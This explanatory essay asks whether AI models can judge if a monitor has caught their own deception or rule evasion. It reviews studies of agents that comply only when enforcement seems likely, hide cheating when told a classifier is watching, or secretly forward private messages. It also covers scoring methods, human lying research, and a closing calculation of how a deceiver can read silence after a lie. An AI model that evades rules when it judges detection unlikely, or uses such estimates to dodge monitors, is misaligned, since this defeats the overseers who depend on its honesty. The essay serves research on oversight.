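# Can AI models tell when their own deception or evasion has gone undetected?

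## What is being asked and how an answer would be scored

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Companies train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. With tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, it can work through a long task step by step, and people call it an agent. Nobody reads everything an agent does, so organisations use a monitor, which is a person, another model or an ordinary program that reads the record of the agent's work and decides whether to flag it.

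One reason to want a monitor is that models sometimes deceive. An early survey, *AI Deception* (2023), counted a system as deceptive if it regularly causes others to hold false beliefs because this serves some end other than the truth. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), requires the false beliefs to benefit the system itself. Both definitions are rather loose for this question. The 2023 survey includes models that merely repeat common human mistakes, but a model that believes a falsehood isn't lying when it repeats it. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, uses a narrower definition, under which a statement is a lie only if the model believes it to be false when making it. This excludes honest mistakes and vagueness, but includes true statements that the model believed to be false.

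Evasion here means getting around a rule without admitting it. *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* (Baum, Binkytė et al., 2026) gives the example of an email agent that negotiates a deal and has been told to keep the messages it handles private. If the agent secretly forwards a message to rescue a stalled negotiation, it has evaded the rule, even if it never says anything false.

The question is whether a model that has engaged in deception or evasion can tell if the monitor noticed. An act is caught if the monitor flagged that particular act, whether or not anyone tells the model. The model's detection estimate is the probability it gives that the monitor has flagged, or will flag, the act. A model can tell whether it was caught to the extent that its detection estimates agree with the monitor's verdicts.

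No study published by December 2026 appears to have made that comparison on a model's own lies, so all the evidence is indirect. *Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) comes about as close as any. It collected answers from several open models under various instructions and used GPT-5-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to flag the deceptive ones. It then showed one of the models, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, its own answers one at a time along with a definition of deception. Qwen recognised 88 to 95 percent of its flagged answers as deceptive. This shows that a model can recognise its own deception, but not that it can tell which lies will be detected. The study didn't ask Qwen whether GPT-5-Nano would flag its answers. The data couldn't have answered that question anyway, because the study counted unflagged answers as non-deceptive and so had no set of undetected lies to test.

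### Watched, flagged, punished

"Getting away with it" combines three separate questions: whether anyone is watching, whether the monitor flagged this act, and whether there will be consequences. In the earlier email agent example, the employer may store the traffic and never look at it. A reviewer may look but miss the forwarded message, or may flag it but act on it only a month later or not at all.

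Baum and colleagues have a notation for part of this. They call an episode of an agent's work "scored", and write ω = 1, if its record feeds back into training, an evaluation or a deployment decision. They write ν = 1 if the scoring would register a violation. A violation can be noticed only if the episode is scored, so ν can never exceed ω, and every violation falls into a noticed, missed or unscored episode. A third symbol, δ, stands for the agent's implicit estimate of ν. This is very nearly a detection estimate, except that the network may compute δ without ever putting it into words, while a detection estimate is a number that somebody can write down and check.

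Consequences are a further step. Writing about crime, Nagin, in *Deterrence*, treats the certainty of punishment as the product of a series of conditional probabilities: the chance of arrest, the chance of conviction given arrest, and so on. There is no reason in principle, he points out, why equal changes at different stages should deter equally, and he reads the evidence as showing that the certainty of arrest deters more than the severity of what comes after. For an AI agent the chain would run

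$$P(\text{consequence}) = P(\text{watched}) \times P(\text{flagged} \mid \text{watched}) \times P(\text{consequence} \mid \text{flagged})$$

In a hypothetical case, a monitor reads half of an agent's work and catches 40 percent of the violations in what it reads, and one flag in ten leads to a consequence. A violation then has a 20 percent chance of being flagged and a 2 percent chance of leading to a consequence. If a model is asked whether it will "get into trouble", 0.02 could be the correct answer, but it would look ten times too low if scored against the monitor's flags. A test question must therefore specify which event it is about, which here is the flag.

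Models can also be wrong about whether they are being watched. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that a group of OpenAI agents wrongly believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts.

### Why caution is easier than evasion

Baum and colleagues open with the example of drivers who slow down before a speed camera and speed up after it. The example is useful because a driver only has to believe that there are cameras on the road to behave this way. She doesn't have to work out whether one has already caught her. This is general caution, which here means behaving differently because someone may be watching.

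Some models respond similarly to just a sentence or two about enforcement. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models play a purchasing assistant under an environmental rule that restricted them to certified suppliers, who cost nearly twice as much as the others. Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt stated the rule as a command and gave no details of enforcement. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell to 34 percent. It returned to 100 percent when the prompt described a likely audit and a large fine. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100 percent even when told of the weak enforcement.

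None of the models had to judge whether an auditor would spot a particular order for toner cartridges. The design also can't separate the effect of a likelier audit from that of a larger fine, because the two rose together. The fine was $2,400 when an audit was unlikely, $4,800 when it was possible and $7,200 when it was likely. Hardly any of the violations were covert. In 96 percent of the 6,743 classified violations, the model mentioned the regulation it was breaking in its stated reasoning.

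In other studies, warnings had weaker or odder effects. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) tested AI agents that make market decisions. Telling them that someone would monitor their behaviour, their thoughts or both generally reduced collusion, but only slightly, and in one arrangement it increased collusion. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), telling agents that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat channel doubled the number of posts about their own tasks. Most of those posts reported a contradictory test, and several addressed "the team lead", so the agents may have seen the auditor as someone to complain to. Cheating also fell slightly, though that comparison was exploratory. An agent's belief that it is being watched can evidently change its behaviour without including any view about which acts the watcher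 will notice.

Adaptive evasion means breaking a rule when one thinks the chance of being caught is low and following it when one thinks the chance is high. A driver who speeds only past cameras she thinks are broken is doing this, and her strategy works exactly as well as her ability to spot broken cameras. If she can't tell them from working ones, she is fined at the same rate as anyone else who speeds past cameras.

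Baum and colleagues' argument about training has the same dependence. They compare an agent that always complies with one that complies only where it expects to be noticed. When the legitimate route has failed and the monitor misses the episode, the always-compliant email agent leaves the deal stalled and earns nothing, while the conditional agent forwards the message, closes the deal and collects the reward. Training therefore favours the conditional agent, but, as they note, only insofar as δ tracks ν. An agent with a poor δ is penalised for forwarding messages that the monitor notices, or loses the reward by holding back where nobody would have noticed. Their evidence that δ is accurate rests largely on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, which concerns whether anyone is watching rather than whether the monitor notices.

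There are signs that models at least attempt the harder judgement. Baum and colleagues describe an experiment by Qi and co-workers on a model trained in environments where cheating was rewarded. In some of its written reasoning, the model weighed the gain from cheating against the probability that a monitor would catch it. Its rate of concealed cheating rose from 4 to 19 percent when it was told that a classifier would review its transcripts. The concealment rate does not show whether the model estimated the probability of being caught accurately.

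### When the model makes the estimate

A model can estimate its chance of detection before the act, just after it, or after seeing how others react, and it has different information at each point. *CALIBER* (2026), a study of confidence in reasoning models, makes the general point that the position of a stated confidence determines what information it can reflect.

Before it acts, the model has only its plan and whatever information it has about the monitor, so it can estimate only how often acts of this kind are detected. Just afterwards, it also has the act itself, including the sentence it wrote, any slip it made, or a log entry that doesn't match. The monitor will read much of the same material, so in principle the model could now review its own work as the monitor would. Later, it may also see reactions, such as a pointed follow-up question from a user or an action that fails for no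 stated reason. The absence of a reaction is hard to interpret because of silent detection, in which the act is flagged but the flag produces nothing the model can observe.

Estimating the chance of being caught before a lie, just after it, and after the user reacts are different skills with different uses. A model can use the first estimate to decide whether to lie, and the second to decide whether to own up or press on. The third may need very little insight into the lie, because the user's reaction can reveal the answer. If the user writes "that isn't true", a model that now puts its chance of being caught at 0.95 has only read the message. Averaging such estimates with the earlier ones would make a model look much more perceptive than it is, so a fair test fixes when each estimate is made and reports the results for each stage separately.

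### Scoring the estimates

The scoring tools come from research on whether models know when their answers are right. They apply unchanged when the outcome is a flagged lie instead of a correct answer. Suppose a model has told $N$ lies. For lie $i$, let $p_i$ be the model's detection estimate, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the monitor flagged the lie and 0 if it missed it.

Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. Of all the lies to which a calibrated model gives 0.3, the monitor catches about 30 percent:

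$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p) = p$$

Discrimination is the ability to assign a higher estimated chance of detection to lies the monitor catches than to those it misses. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes discrimination from calibration and measures only discrimination, on the grounds that models' self-reported numbers are often off in scale but still roughly in the right order.

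The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The name goes back to a kind of graph, but the number has a simple meaning. Draw one caught lie and one missed lie at random. AUROC is the chance that the caught one has the higher estimate, with a tie counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{caught}} > p_{\text{missed}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{caught}} = p_{\text{missed}})$$

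Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the model tends to have things backwards.

Signed error is the average estimate minus the actual catch rate:

$$\text{Signed error} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i$$

A positive value means the model overestimates the monitor. A negative value means it thinks it is getting away with more than it is.

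Last comes the Brier score, the mean squared difference between estimate and outcome. Lower is better:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

The Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if flagged, 0 if not), is a strictly proper scoring rule. If the true chance of a flag is $q$ and the model states $p$, the expected score is $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. Lower scores are better, and this is lowest at $p = q$, so stating any other probability worsens the expected score.

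Suppose a monitor catches 40 of 100 lies, and two models estimate the chance that each lie was caught. Model A gives 0.4 every time. Model B gives 0.9 for 50 of the lies and 0.5 for the other 50. The monitor catches 30 of the first group and 10 of the second.

Model A has perfect calibration. Its Brier score is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) warns about this problem, in which a constant estimate equal to the overall rate has no calibration error but does not distinguish one case from another.

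Model B does worse on the Brier score. Each of its 30 caught lies at 0.9 adds 0.01, each of its 20 missed lies at 0.9 adds 0.81, and each of its 50 lies at 0.5 adds 0.25, for a total of 29, or 0.29 per lie. Its average estimate is 0.7 against a catch rate of 0.4, a signed error of +0.30. However, B ranks its lies better than chance. Of the 40 × 60 = 2,400 pairs of one caught and one missed lie, the caught lie has the higher estimate in 1,200, the two are tied in 1,000, and the missed lie has the higher estimate in 200. Counting each tie as half gives 1,700 out of 2,400, an AUROC of 0.71. Although B is badly calibrated, it is the only one of the two models whose estimates distinguish riskier lies from safer ones.

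B's fault is also easy to correct. Subtracting 0.3 from every estimate, so that 0.9 becomes 0.6 and 0.5 becomes 0.2, lowers its Brier score to 0.20, which is better than A's. The AUROC stays the same because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains, it depends only on the ranking, which the subtraction doesn't change.

| Estimates for the same 100 lies | 50 riskier lies (30 caught) | 50 safer lies (10 caught) | Signed error | Brier score | AUROC |
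|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 0.5 | +0.30 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Model B, lowered by 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| Model C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.29 |

Signed error can be misleading. Model C's average estimate is exactly right even though it has the two groups of lies reversed.

The Brier score mixes calibration and discrimination, and a standard identity, the Murphy decomposition, takes them apart again:

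$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$$

Reliability is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the catch rate among the lies that received it, so zero is best. Resolution measures how far those catch rates spread around the overall rate $\bar{y}$. The last term depends only on the monitor and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 here. Model A has 0 for both reliability and resolution. Model B has 0.09 for reliability and 0.04 for resolution, so its score is 0.09 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.29. Lowering B's stated probabilities to match the catch rates would reduce its reliability term to zero without changing its resolution.

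*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence that a model states in words, confidence inferred from its behaviour and confidence read from its internal activity. Average calibration error was nearly the same for all three, between 0.036 and 0.043, but the behavioural signal had more than twice the resolution of the verbal one. Measuring calibration alone would have missed that difference. The pooled figures cover partly different questions, so the exact values deserve some caution.

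Which property matters more depends on how the model uses the estimate. Suppose it tells only the half of the 100 lies that it rates safer. Model B then has 10 of its 50 lies caught, a rate of 20 percent, while Model A can't tell which lies are safer and stays at around 40 percent. Only discrimination matters for this choice, so B's inflated estimates do it no harm. If the model instead lies only when it puts the risk below 0.3, B never lies, because its lowest estimate is 0.5, and from the outside it looks like an honest model. If its estimates all dropped by 0.3, it would tell 50 lies. Overestimating the monitor can therefore hold a model back, but only while the overestimate lasts, and a model with B's ordering would need only one correction, the same for every lie, to start lying.

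A Brier score also means little without a baseline. If a monitor catches only 5 lies in 100, a model that always estimates a 0.05 chance of being caught scores 0.0475, which looks very good but takes no skill. A model's score should therefore be compared with the score from always guessing the catch rate on the same lies. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to grade how well 15 leading models judged their own answers, and several did worse than a calibrated random baseline despite reasonable accuracy.

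An AUROC of 0.5 also has two possible causes. The model may not recognize what gives its lies away, or nothing in the lies may determine which ones are caught. If a monitor reads a random 40 percent of transcripts and catches every lie in them, chance determines which lies it catches, and the best estimate anyone could give in advance is Model A's 0.4 for every lie. Baum and colleagues make the related point that random audits blunt δ. A low score on such a monitor would not show whether the model can recognize what gives its lies away, so a test needs a monitor whose verdicts depend on something in the lies themselves.

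### Enough of both kinds

AUROC compares caught lies with missed ones, so it is undefined unless a test contains both. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a large study of how models grade answers in different languages, confirms that both outcomes occur in all 6,480 of its experimental conditions before reporting any AUROC. A test can easily fail that check. On one of the three question sets that Asad and colleagues used, the monitor flagged at most 1 percent of answers under ordinary instructions, but 99 percent of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B when the instructions asked for a plain falsehood. The set has 100 questions, so in either case about one answer falls in the smaller group, and every pair that AUROC compares would include it.

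If the monitor catches everything or nothing, a perfect Brier score doesn't show whether a model can tell when it has gone undetected. A model could get that score by always giving a detection probability of 1 in the first case or 0 in the second.

The test also needs more than a few examples of each kind. Okamoto and colleagues ran each of their conditions 25 times and estimated that the 95 percent confidence interval for a single condition was roughly 20 percentage points wide. That width is about right for rates near 0 or 100 percent, where many of their conditions lie, but the interval is wider for rates in the middle. If a monitor catches 10 lies out of 25, its true catch rate could plausibly be from about 23 to 59 percent. If it catches 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 31 to 50 percent.

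The precision of an AUROC estimate depends mostly on the size of the smaller group. Model B's 0.71, with 40 caught lies and 60 missed ones, has an interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. If the monitor had caught only 5 of the 100 lies and B had ordered them just as well, the interval would be about 0.5 to 0.9, and the test could barely distinguish B from chance despite containing 100 lies. Asad and colleagues had this problem with GPT-OSS-20B. One of their comparisons reversed the pattern seen in the other models, and they note that it rests on only 33 flagged answers.

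Asking a model ten times about the same lie produces ten estimates but only one verdict to score them against, so repetition helps less than one might hope. The multilingual study had each answer judged in six languages, and it treats the six copies as one observation of whether the answer was right, because that fact is the same for all six.

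## What people who lie believe about being caught

Psychologists have had people lie to an audience, asked the liars how many listeners would notice, and compared their answers with the number who did. Nobody has yet made this comparison with AI models. The best-known experiments found that liars overestimate how easily others can tell they are lying, and this is how the research is usually summarized, though some other experiments did not find the same effect. The finding also concerns only the average. Few researchers have checked whether liars know which of their lies worked, and those who have checked found little sign that they do.

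*The illusion of transparency* (Gilovich, Savitsky and Medvec, 1998) is the usual source on this question. The term refers to people's tendency to overestimate how well others can read their inner states. Three of the paper's experiments were about lying. In the basic game, one player lies and predicts how many of the others will identify the liar, and then the others guess. Liars overestimated their chances of detection in all three experiments. According to secondary accounts, they expected about half of the others to identify them, and about a quarter did.

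Being right a quarter of the time may be no better than guessing. If one of five players is lying, each of the others has four people to suspect and will pick the liar a quarter of the time by chance. A liar facing players who guess could misjudge how often lies are caught on average, but could not predict which lies would fail. The same is true of a monitor that reads transcripts at random.

Gilovich and colleagues explain the overestimate by anchoring and adjustment. For example, a liar whose heart is pounding might start with the feeling that nine in ten listeners must notice, which is her anchor. She knows they can't feel her pulse, so she lowers her estimate, but only to five in ten, when just three will notice. The same researchers found that people also overestimate how apparent their disgust is, which fits this explanation, since disgust is a strong feeling too. A later review, *The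 Spotlight Effect and the Illusion of Transparency*, uses the same idea to explain why people overestimate how much others notice their behaviour and appearance.

A rival explanation doesn't depend on the liar's feelings. People find it hard to set aside what they know when they imagine what someone else knows, a tendency that economists and psychologists call the curse of knowledge. A liar knows that her statement is false, so its falsity may seem obvious to her. Both explanations predict the same error in the lying game, but they would predict different results for someone who had the liar's knowledge without the liar's feelings.

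### Knowing a secret and feeling it leak

In *The Illusion of Transparency in Negotiations*, Van Boven, Gilovich and Medvec (2003) studied people who were bargaining. The negotiators had preferences to hide but didn't have to say anything false, so the experiments are about concealment more than lying.

In the first study, 24 Cornell undergraduates who hadn't met before negotiated in pairs. Each played the provost of a university campus, and each pair had to divide eight social psychologists between their campuses. Each psychologist was worth between −5 and +5 points to a player. The two players' values differed somewhat, and they had to keep their point sheets hidden. After about five minutes, and again at the end, each player estimated the chance that her partner could name the psychologists worth the most and least to her. The experimenters told the players that a random guess would be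 right 12.5 percent of the time.

After five minutes, the players' estimates were roughly right. By the end, usually after about half an hour, they overestimated their partners by 14 percentage points for the most valuable psychologist and by 13 for the least valuable. The players knew their own preferences from the start, so if that knowledge fully explained the error, the error should have been there from the start too.

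That argument fits one of the two questions better than the other. For the least valuable psychologist, the players' estimates rose from 58 to 76 percent over the negotiation, as expected if people feel that they are gradually giving themselves away. For the most valuable one, the estimates hardly changed, from 69 to 72 percent, and the error appeared because the partners' accuracy fell from 71 to 58 percent. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that top choices are easy to spot early on and harder to pick out once the pair has discussed all eight psychologists and the possible trades. If so, the players' mistake was failing to notice that their partners had lost track, rather than feeling that they had given away a secret.

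A second experiment showed that people overestimate how clearly they come across even when they aren't hiding anything. In it, 240 business students took part in a six-party negotiation about building a seaport. Their courses had taught them to share information about their priorities, and in a separate group of 22 students who had just finished the same exercise, every one reported mostly sharing. The students who represented the port's investors estimated how many of the other five negotiators could tell how important each of five issues was to the investors. By the final vote, they overestimated this number for each of their four most important issues.

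The third experiment tested the rival explanation directly. Twelve pairs of Northwestern undergraduates, each with a buyer and a seller, bargained over fifteen psychologists. Another 24 students each read one negotiator's instructions and then watched a video of that person's negotiation. Each observer therefore knew the negotiator's secret preferences but had never had to hide them. Both the negotiators and the observers estimated how likely the other side was to identify those preferences.

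On average, the negotiators put the chance at 64 percent and the observers put it at 56. Buyers and sellers both overestimated by 20 points for their most important psychologists. For their least important ones, buyers overestimated by 4 points and sellers by 25. These overestimates average about 17 points, so the true rate must have been around 47 percent. The observers were therefore about 9 points too high, an error that knowledge alone can produce. The negotiators' estimates were another 8 points higher, which Van Boven and colleagues attributed to the experience of having been there, where "a blush here, an averted gaze there" felt more revealing than it was.

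The design is clever, but the 8-point difference could have another source. The observers could see the negotiators on video, while a negotiator is busy and can't see her own face. The observers may have given lower figures because they could see how little was showing, and they would have done so however the negotiators felt. The sample is also small, and the knowledge effect was uneven, since only the observers matched to sellers clearly overestimated.

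Van Boven and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Vorauer and Claude that is closer to an AI model's situation because nobody met face to face. Participants exchanged notes with a fictitious partner whose replies the experimenters had written. They overestimated how easily others would discern their goals in the exercise, but no more than observers who only knew the goals. Without live interaction, participants still made the error that comes from knowing the goals, but not the additional error that seems to come from feeling exposed.

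### Where the overestimate goes missing

A later pair of experiments raised a third possibility, that people simply believe lies are easy to spot. Participants read out true and false memories from their own lives to an audience. Both liars and truth-tellers overestimated how many listeners would take them for the liar. The truth-tellers had no lie to give away, but they may have felt nervous and thought their nerves looked like guilt, or they may just have overestimated how suspicious audiences are. Participants also overestimated how many listeners would correctly identify the liar, which is what one would expect if they thought lies were easy to detect.

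The second of these experiments used an easier task and a scale of doubt instead of a forced choice. This time the doubt ratings did distinguish lies from truths, though with some error. A forced choice loses much of the information about doubt, since a listener who is slightly uneasy about a story and one who is sure it's invented may both name the same person. This could account for some of liars' apparent overestimates. If a liar senses a listener's doubts, but the listener then names somebody else, the liar is counted as wrong even though the doubts were real.

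Other researchers did not find the illusion among liars. In three experiments with a similar game, one with 34 children and adolescents and two with 91 and 135 undergraduates, truth-tellers overestimated how many other players would believe them, but liars did not overestimate how many would detect their lies. Liars also expected more detection when asked how many players thought they were lying than when asked how many thought they were telling the truth. If every player must choose one or the other, both questions measure the same thing, so part of any average error may come from the wording.

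The most useful recent evidence comes from *Why Don't People Lie More?* (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia, 2025), in which 100 students at the University of California, San Diego each recorded two thirty-second videos. In one, they described a *New York Times* story after seeing its headline and picture. In the other, they saw a blank screen and had to either make up a news event or admit that the screen was blank. Nearly all made something up. Students could earn $10 for each video that convinced a viewer. They then estimated how many of ten viewers would judge each of their videos correctly, and earned $2 for each correct estimate. Afterwards, 193 people online watched 20 videos each and earned money for judging them correctly.

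The students expected 49 percent of viewers to catch their lies, and 48 percent did. They expected 67 percent to believe their true videos, but only 56 percent did.

| What others had to work out | Expected | Actual | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A negotiator's most valued psychologist, after five minutes (Van Boven and colleagues) | 69% | 71% | −2 |
| The same, at the end | 72% | 58% | +14 |
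| A negotiator's least valued psychologist, after five minutes | 58% | 50% | +8 |
| The same, at the end | 76% | 63% | +13 |
| That a false news video was false (Gneezy and Serra-Garcia) | 49% | 48% | +1 |
| That a true news video was true | 67% | 56% | +11 |

This result counts against both of the older explanations. If liars feel that their lies show, or project their own knowledge onto the audience, they should overestimate how often viewers catch them, and these students didn't. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia point out that projection fits the students' beliefs about their true videos but not their beliefs about the false ones. They conclude that the mistake has something to do with telling the truth in particular. But the students recorded their videos alone at a computer, so the result leaves open what happens when a liar has to look at the person she is lying to.

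The results may differ because the audiences had different tasks. Liars apparently expected about half of the audience to catch them in both the 1998 game and the video experiment. Viewers who must call each video true or false, when half are false, will be right about half the time even if they are guessing. Players who must pick one liar out of a group will be right much less often. If people say "about half" whenever they don't know, they will look too pessimistic in the game and perfectly calibrated in the video experiment, even though their insight is the same in both. This can't be the whole explanation, because Van Boven and colleagues found a gap between negotiators and observers who were forecasting the same guesses. But the signed error depends on the audience's accuracy as well as the liar's estimate. A liar who always says 50 percent would underestimate an audience that catches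 more than half of lies and overestimate one that catches fewer.

### Do liars know which lies worked?

Gneezy and Serra-Garcia also compared the estimates with the outcomes video by video, which tests discrimination. For true videos the relation was modest, and each extra 10 percentage points of expected belief went with 2.4 points more actual belief. For false videos, students who thought their lie was especially convincing were believed no more than students who thought it was weak.

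These students resemble Model A in the scoring example, except that their estimates varied and the variation was worthless.

About 19 viewers judged each video, so the measured success of any single lie is rough. Still, the true videos had the same number of viewers, and the relation appeared there. If the null result for false videos is about as precise as the result for true videos, it rules out a strong relation but not a weak one, of up to perhaps 1.5 points for every 10. Another limit, which more viewers wouldn't remove, is that each student told only one lie. The comparison is therefore between people, and it tests whether better liars know that they are better. It doesn't test whether one person who tells twenty lies could sort them into safe and risky ones, which is closer to what a test on an AI model would measure.

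The lies may also have been about equally detectable, in which case nobody could have ranked them. *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015) mentions earlier work from the same laboratory in which the people who deceived others successfully also spotted deceit successfully, which would be odd if success at lying were just luck. But that finding is about differences between people, and lies by the same person may differ much less in how detectable they are.

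A larger group of studies addresses the cruder question of whether people who call themselves good liars are good liars. Elaad and Gonen-Gal (2022), in *Face-to-Face Lying*, had 156 people from the local community rate their own abilities and play a game in pairs. The sender hid a white or a black ball in one fist and tried to convince the receiver that it was white. The receiver wrote down, out of the sender's sight, whether they believed this, so senders never learned during the game which lies had worked. After ten rounds the players swapped roles.

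People who rated themselves as better liars lied more often. Their ratings explained about 10 percent of the variation in how often people lied, and did not predict how well the lies worked. This fits the video experiment, but the game was a poor test of skill. Claiming that a ball is white leaves little room for skill, and the average sender lied about four times in ten rounds, so each person's success rate is based on only a few lies. The link between self-ratings and how often people lied is also uncertain, because it disappeared in a second experiment with 100 people, where the points favoured lying.

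Other work points the same way but doesn't settle the matter. In *What makes a good liar?*, Atkinson (2019) had people lie or tell the truth under various conditions and showed their statements to untrained observers. The speakers' confidence in their own ability did not closely match how well they did. Nor do people consistently rate themselves as good or bad liars. *Lying about money and game points by men and women* describes most people as rating their lying ability average or low, although many of their lies go unnoticed, whereas the players in the ball game rated themselves slightly above average. In the card game of *An Honest Joker reveals stereotypical beliefs about the face of deception*, players who tried to mislead expected about 58 percent of observers to choose the card the players wanted, which suggests they didn't think their lies were obvious from their faces.

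A self-rating also differs from a detection estimate. "I'm a good liar" covers a lifetime of lies to parents, bosses and strangers. Somebody could be right about that and bad at judging whether the last lie worked, or the other way round. The rating may also relate only loosely to what is going on inside the liar. *Personality, Demographic, and Psychophysiological Correlates of People's Self-Assessed Lying Abilities* (2018) found that people who rated themselves as good liars had larger bodily reactions in the Concealed Information Test, which measures responses to details that only someone with hidden knowledge would recognise. Ordinary listeners can't see most of those reactions, so this needn't make such people worse liars, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that confident liars feel the least.

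Expert liars may do better. In four studies, Kenrick (2023), in *My Mum was a cop…*, compared people with different amounts of lying experience and found that expert liars had a more accurate view of their own performance. Becoming an expert took focused, strategic use of lying, not just a lot of practice. Kenrick scored performance from cues in speech and behaviour, and deliberately left out listeners' verdicts because listeners have biases of their own. So the experts knew how well they were controlling their cues, but the studies didn't measure whether listeners would have believed them, which is what matters for being caught.

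Kenrick also offers a good reason why most people don't improve. In everyday life they get almost no feedback on their lies, whereas weather forecasters see whether it rained. Someone who tells a friend that dinner was delicious rarely finds out whether the friend believed it. The liar can only go by the friend's manner, which is a weak and sometimes deliberately misleading guide, since the friend has every reason to smile either way.

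### Bad estimates still change what people do

People act on these beliefs even though they are inaccurate. In another experiment, Gneezy and Serra-Garcia let 276 students choose whether to record a true video for $10 or a false one for $20. When students got the money whether or not anyone believed them, about four in five chose to lie. When they got it only if they convinced a viewer, one in three lied.

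Gneezy and Serra-Garcia read this as evidence that people tell the truth partly because they wrongly think it is more persuasive. That belief can explain only some of the truth-telling. Going by the first group's estimates, a false video was worth about 0.51 × $20 = $10.20 on average and a true one 0.67 × $10 = $6.70, so lying paid $3.50 more. With correct beliefs the figures would be $10.40 and $5.60, so lying would pay $4.80 more. When nobody had to be convinced, it paid $10 more. Having to convince someone would therefore reduce the advantage of lying by $5.20 even if every student knew the true odds, and the mistaken belief reduces it by only another $1.30. Gneezy and Serra-Garcia also use risk aversion and a dislike of lying to explain the students' choices, and both seem necessary.

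So an audience that catches about half of all lies, no better than chance, was enough to deter most of these students. Their caution was general, like that of drivers on a road with speed cameras, and didn't require any sense of which lies the audience would catch.

### What depends on having feelings

The human evidence for the illusion of transparency doesn't support predicting that AI models will overestimate their monitors. In the best-known explanation, liars start from what they feel, such as a pounding heart, and adjust too little when they estimate what others can see. These experiments don't show that a language model has such a feeling, or that its estimates would start from it if it did. A monitor that reads text also can't see a blush, although a model's written reasoning may reveal much more than a blush would if the monitor can read it.

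The other explanations don't require feelings. Knowing that its statement is false is enough to make a model susceptible to the curse of knowledge, and in the third negotiation experiment knowledge alone accounted for about half of the overestimate. A model could also learn from training text that lies are easy to spot, since many of the people who wrote it presumably believe this. But the text may also include the standard finding that people detect lies only slightly better than chance, and a model that relied on this might underestimate a monitor that is much better than people. Models also tend to rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own, which could further lower their estimate of the chance of being caught. These influences have opposite effects of unknown size, so the human results don't predict whether a model will overestimate or underestimate that chance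 on average.

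## What silence and reactions can tell a deceiver

A model cannot tell by introspection alone whether a monitor caught its lie. Suppose a model tells the same lie, word for word, while working for two companies. One company's monitor can open the spreadsheet the lie is about and flags the lie, while the other's reads only the conversation and misses it. The model's internal state is the same in both cases, so introspection can't reveal which company caught the lie. Introspection still helps a little, because the model may know that its statement was false and which part of its story is weak. Beyond that, it has to rely on what it believes about the monitor and what it sees happen next.

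People who detect a lie often don't react, and the conversation goes on just as it would if they had missed it. Silence may still be evidence that the lie was missed, and the strength of that evidence is easy to calculate.

### How much silence is worth

Let $d$ be the monitor's detection rate and $v$ the chance that a detection has an effect the deceiver can see. Assume for now that a missed lie never has such an effect. Silence can then come about in two ways. Either the monitor catches the lie and gives no sign, which has probability $d(1-v)$, or it misses the lie, which has probability $1-d$. These add up to $1-dv$, so the chance that the monitor caught the lie, given silence, is

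$$P(\text{caught} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{d(1-v)}{1-dv}$$

If a monitor catches 60 of every 100 lies and half of its detections have a visible effect, 30 lies draw a reaction and 70 are followed by silence. The monitor caught 30 of those 70, or 43 percent.

| Chance that a detection is visible ($v$) | Caught, with a visible effect | Caught silently | Missed | Chance of having been caught, given silence |
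|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 54 | 6 | 40 | 0.13 |

If detections are never visible, silence carries no information, and the right estimate of the chance that a lie was caught is still the 0.60 the deceiver should have started with. Even when nine in ten detections are visible, the monitor has caught about one in eight of the lies that seem to have passed.

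Delayed reactions make silence even weaker evidence. If only a fraction $g$ of the eventual reactions would have arrived by now, $vg$ replaces $v$ in the formula. With $d = 0.6$ and $v = 0.9$, the correct estimate of the probability that the lie was detected is 0.60 just after the lie, 0.45 when half of the reactions would have arrived, 0.22 when nine-tenths would have, and 0.13 when all would have. If reviewers read their queue on Fridays, a quiet first hour earlier in the week gives a deceiver no evidence that the lie went undetected.

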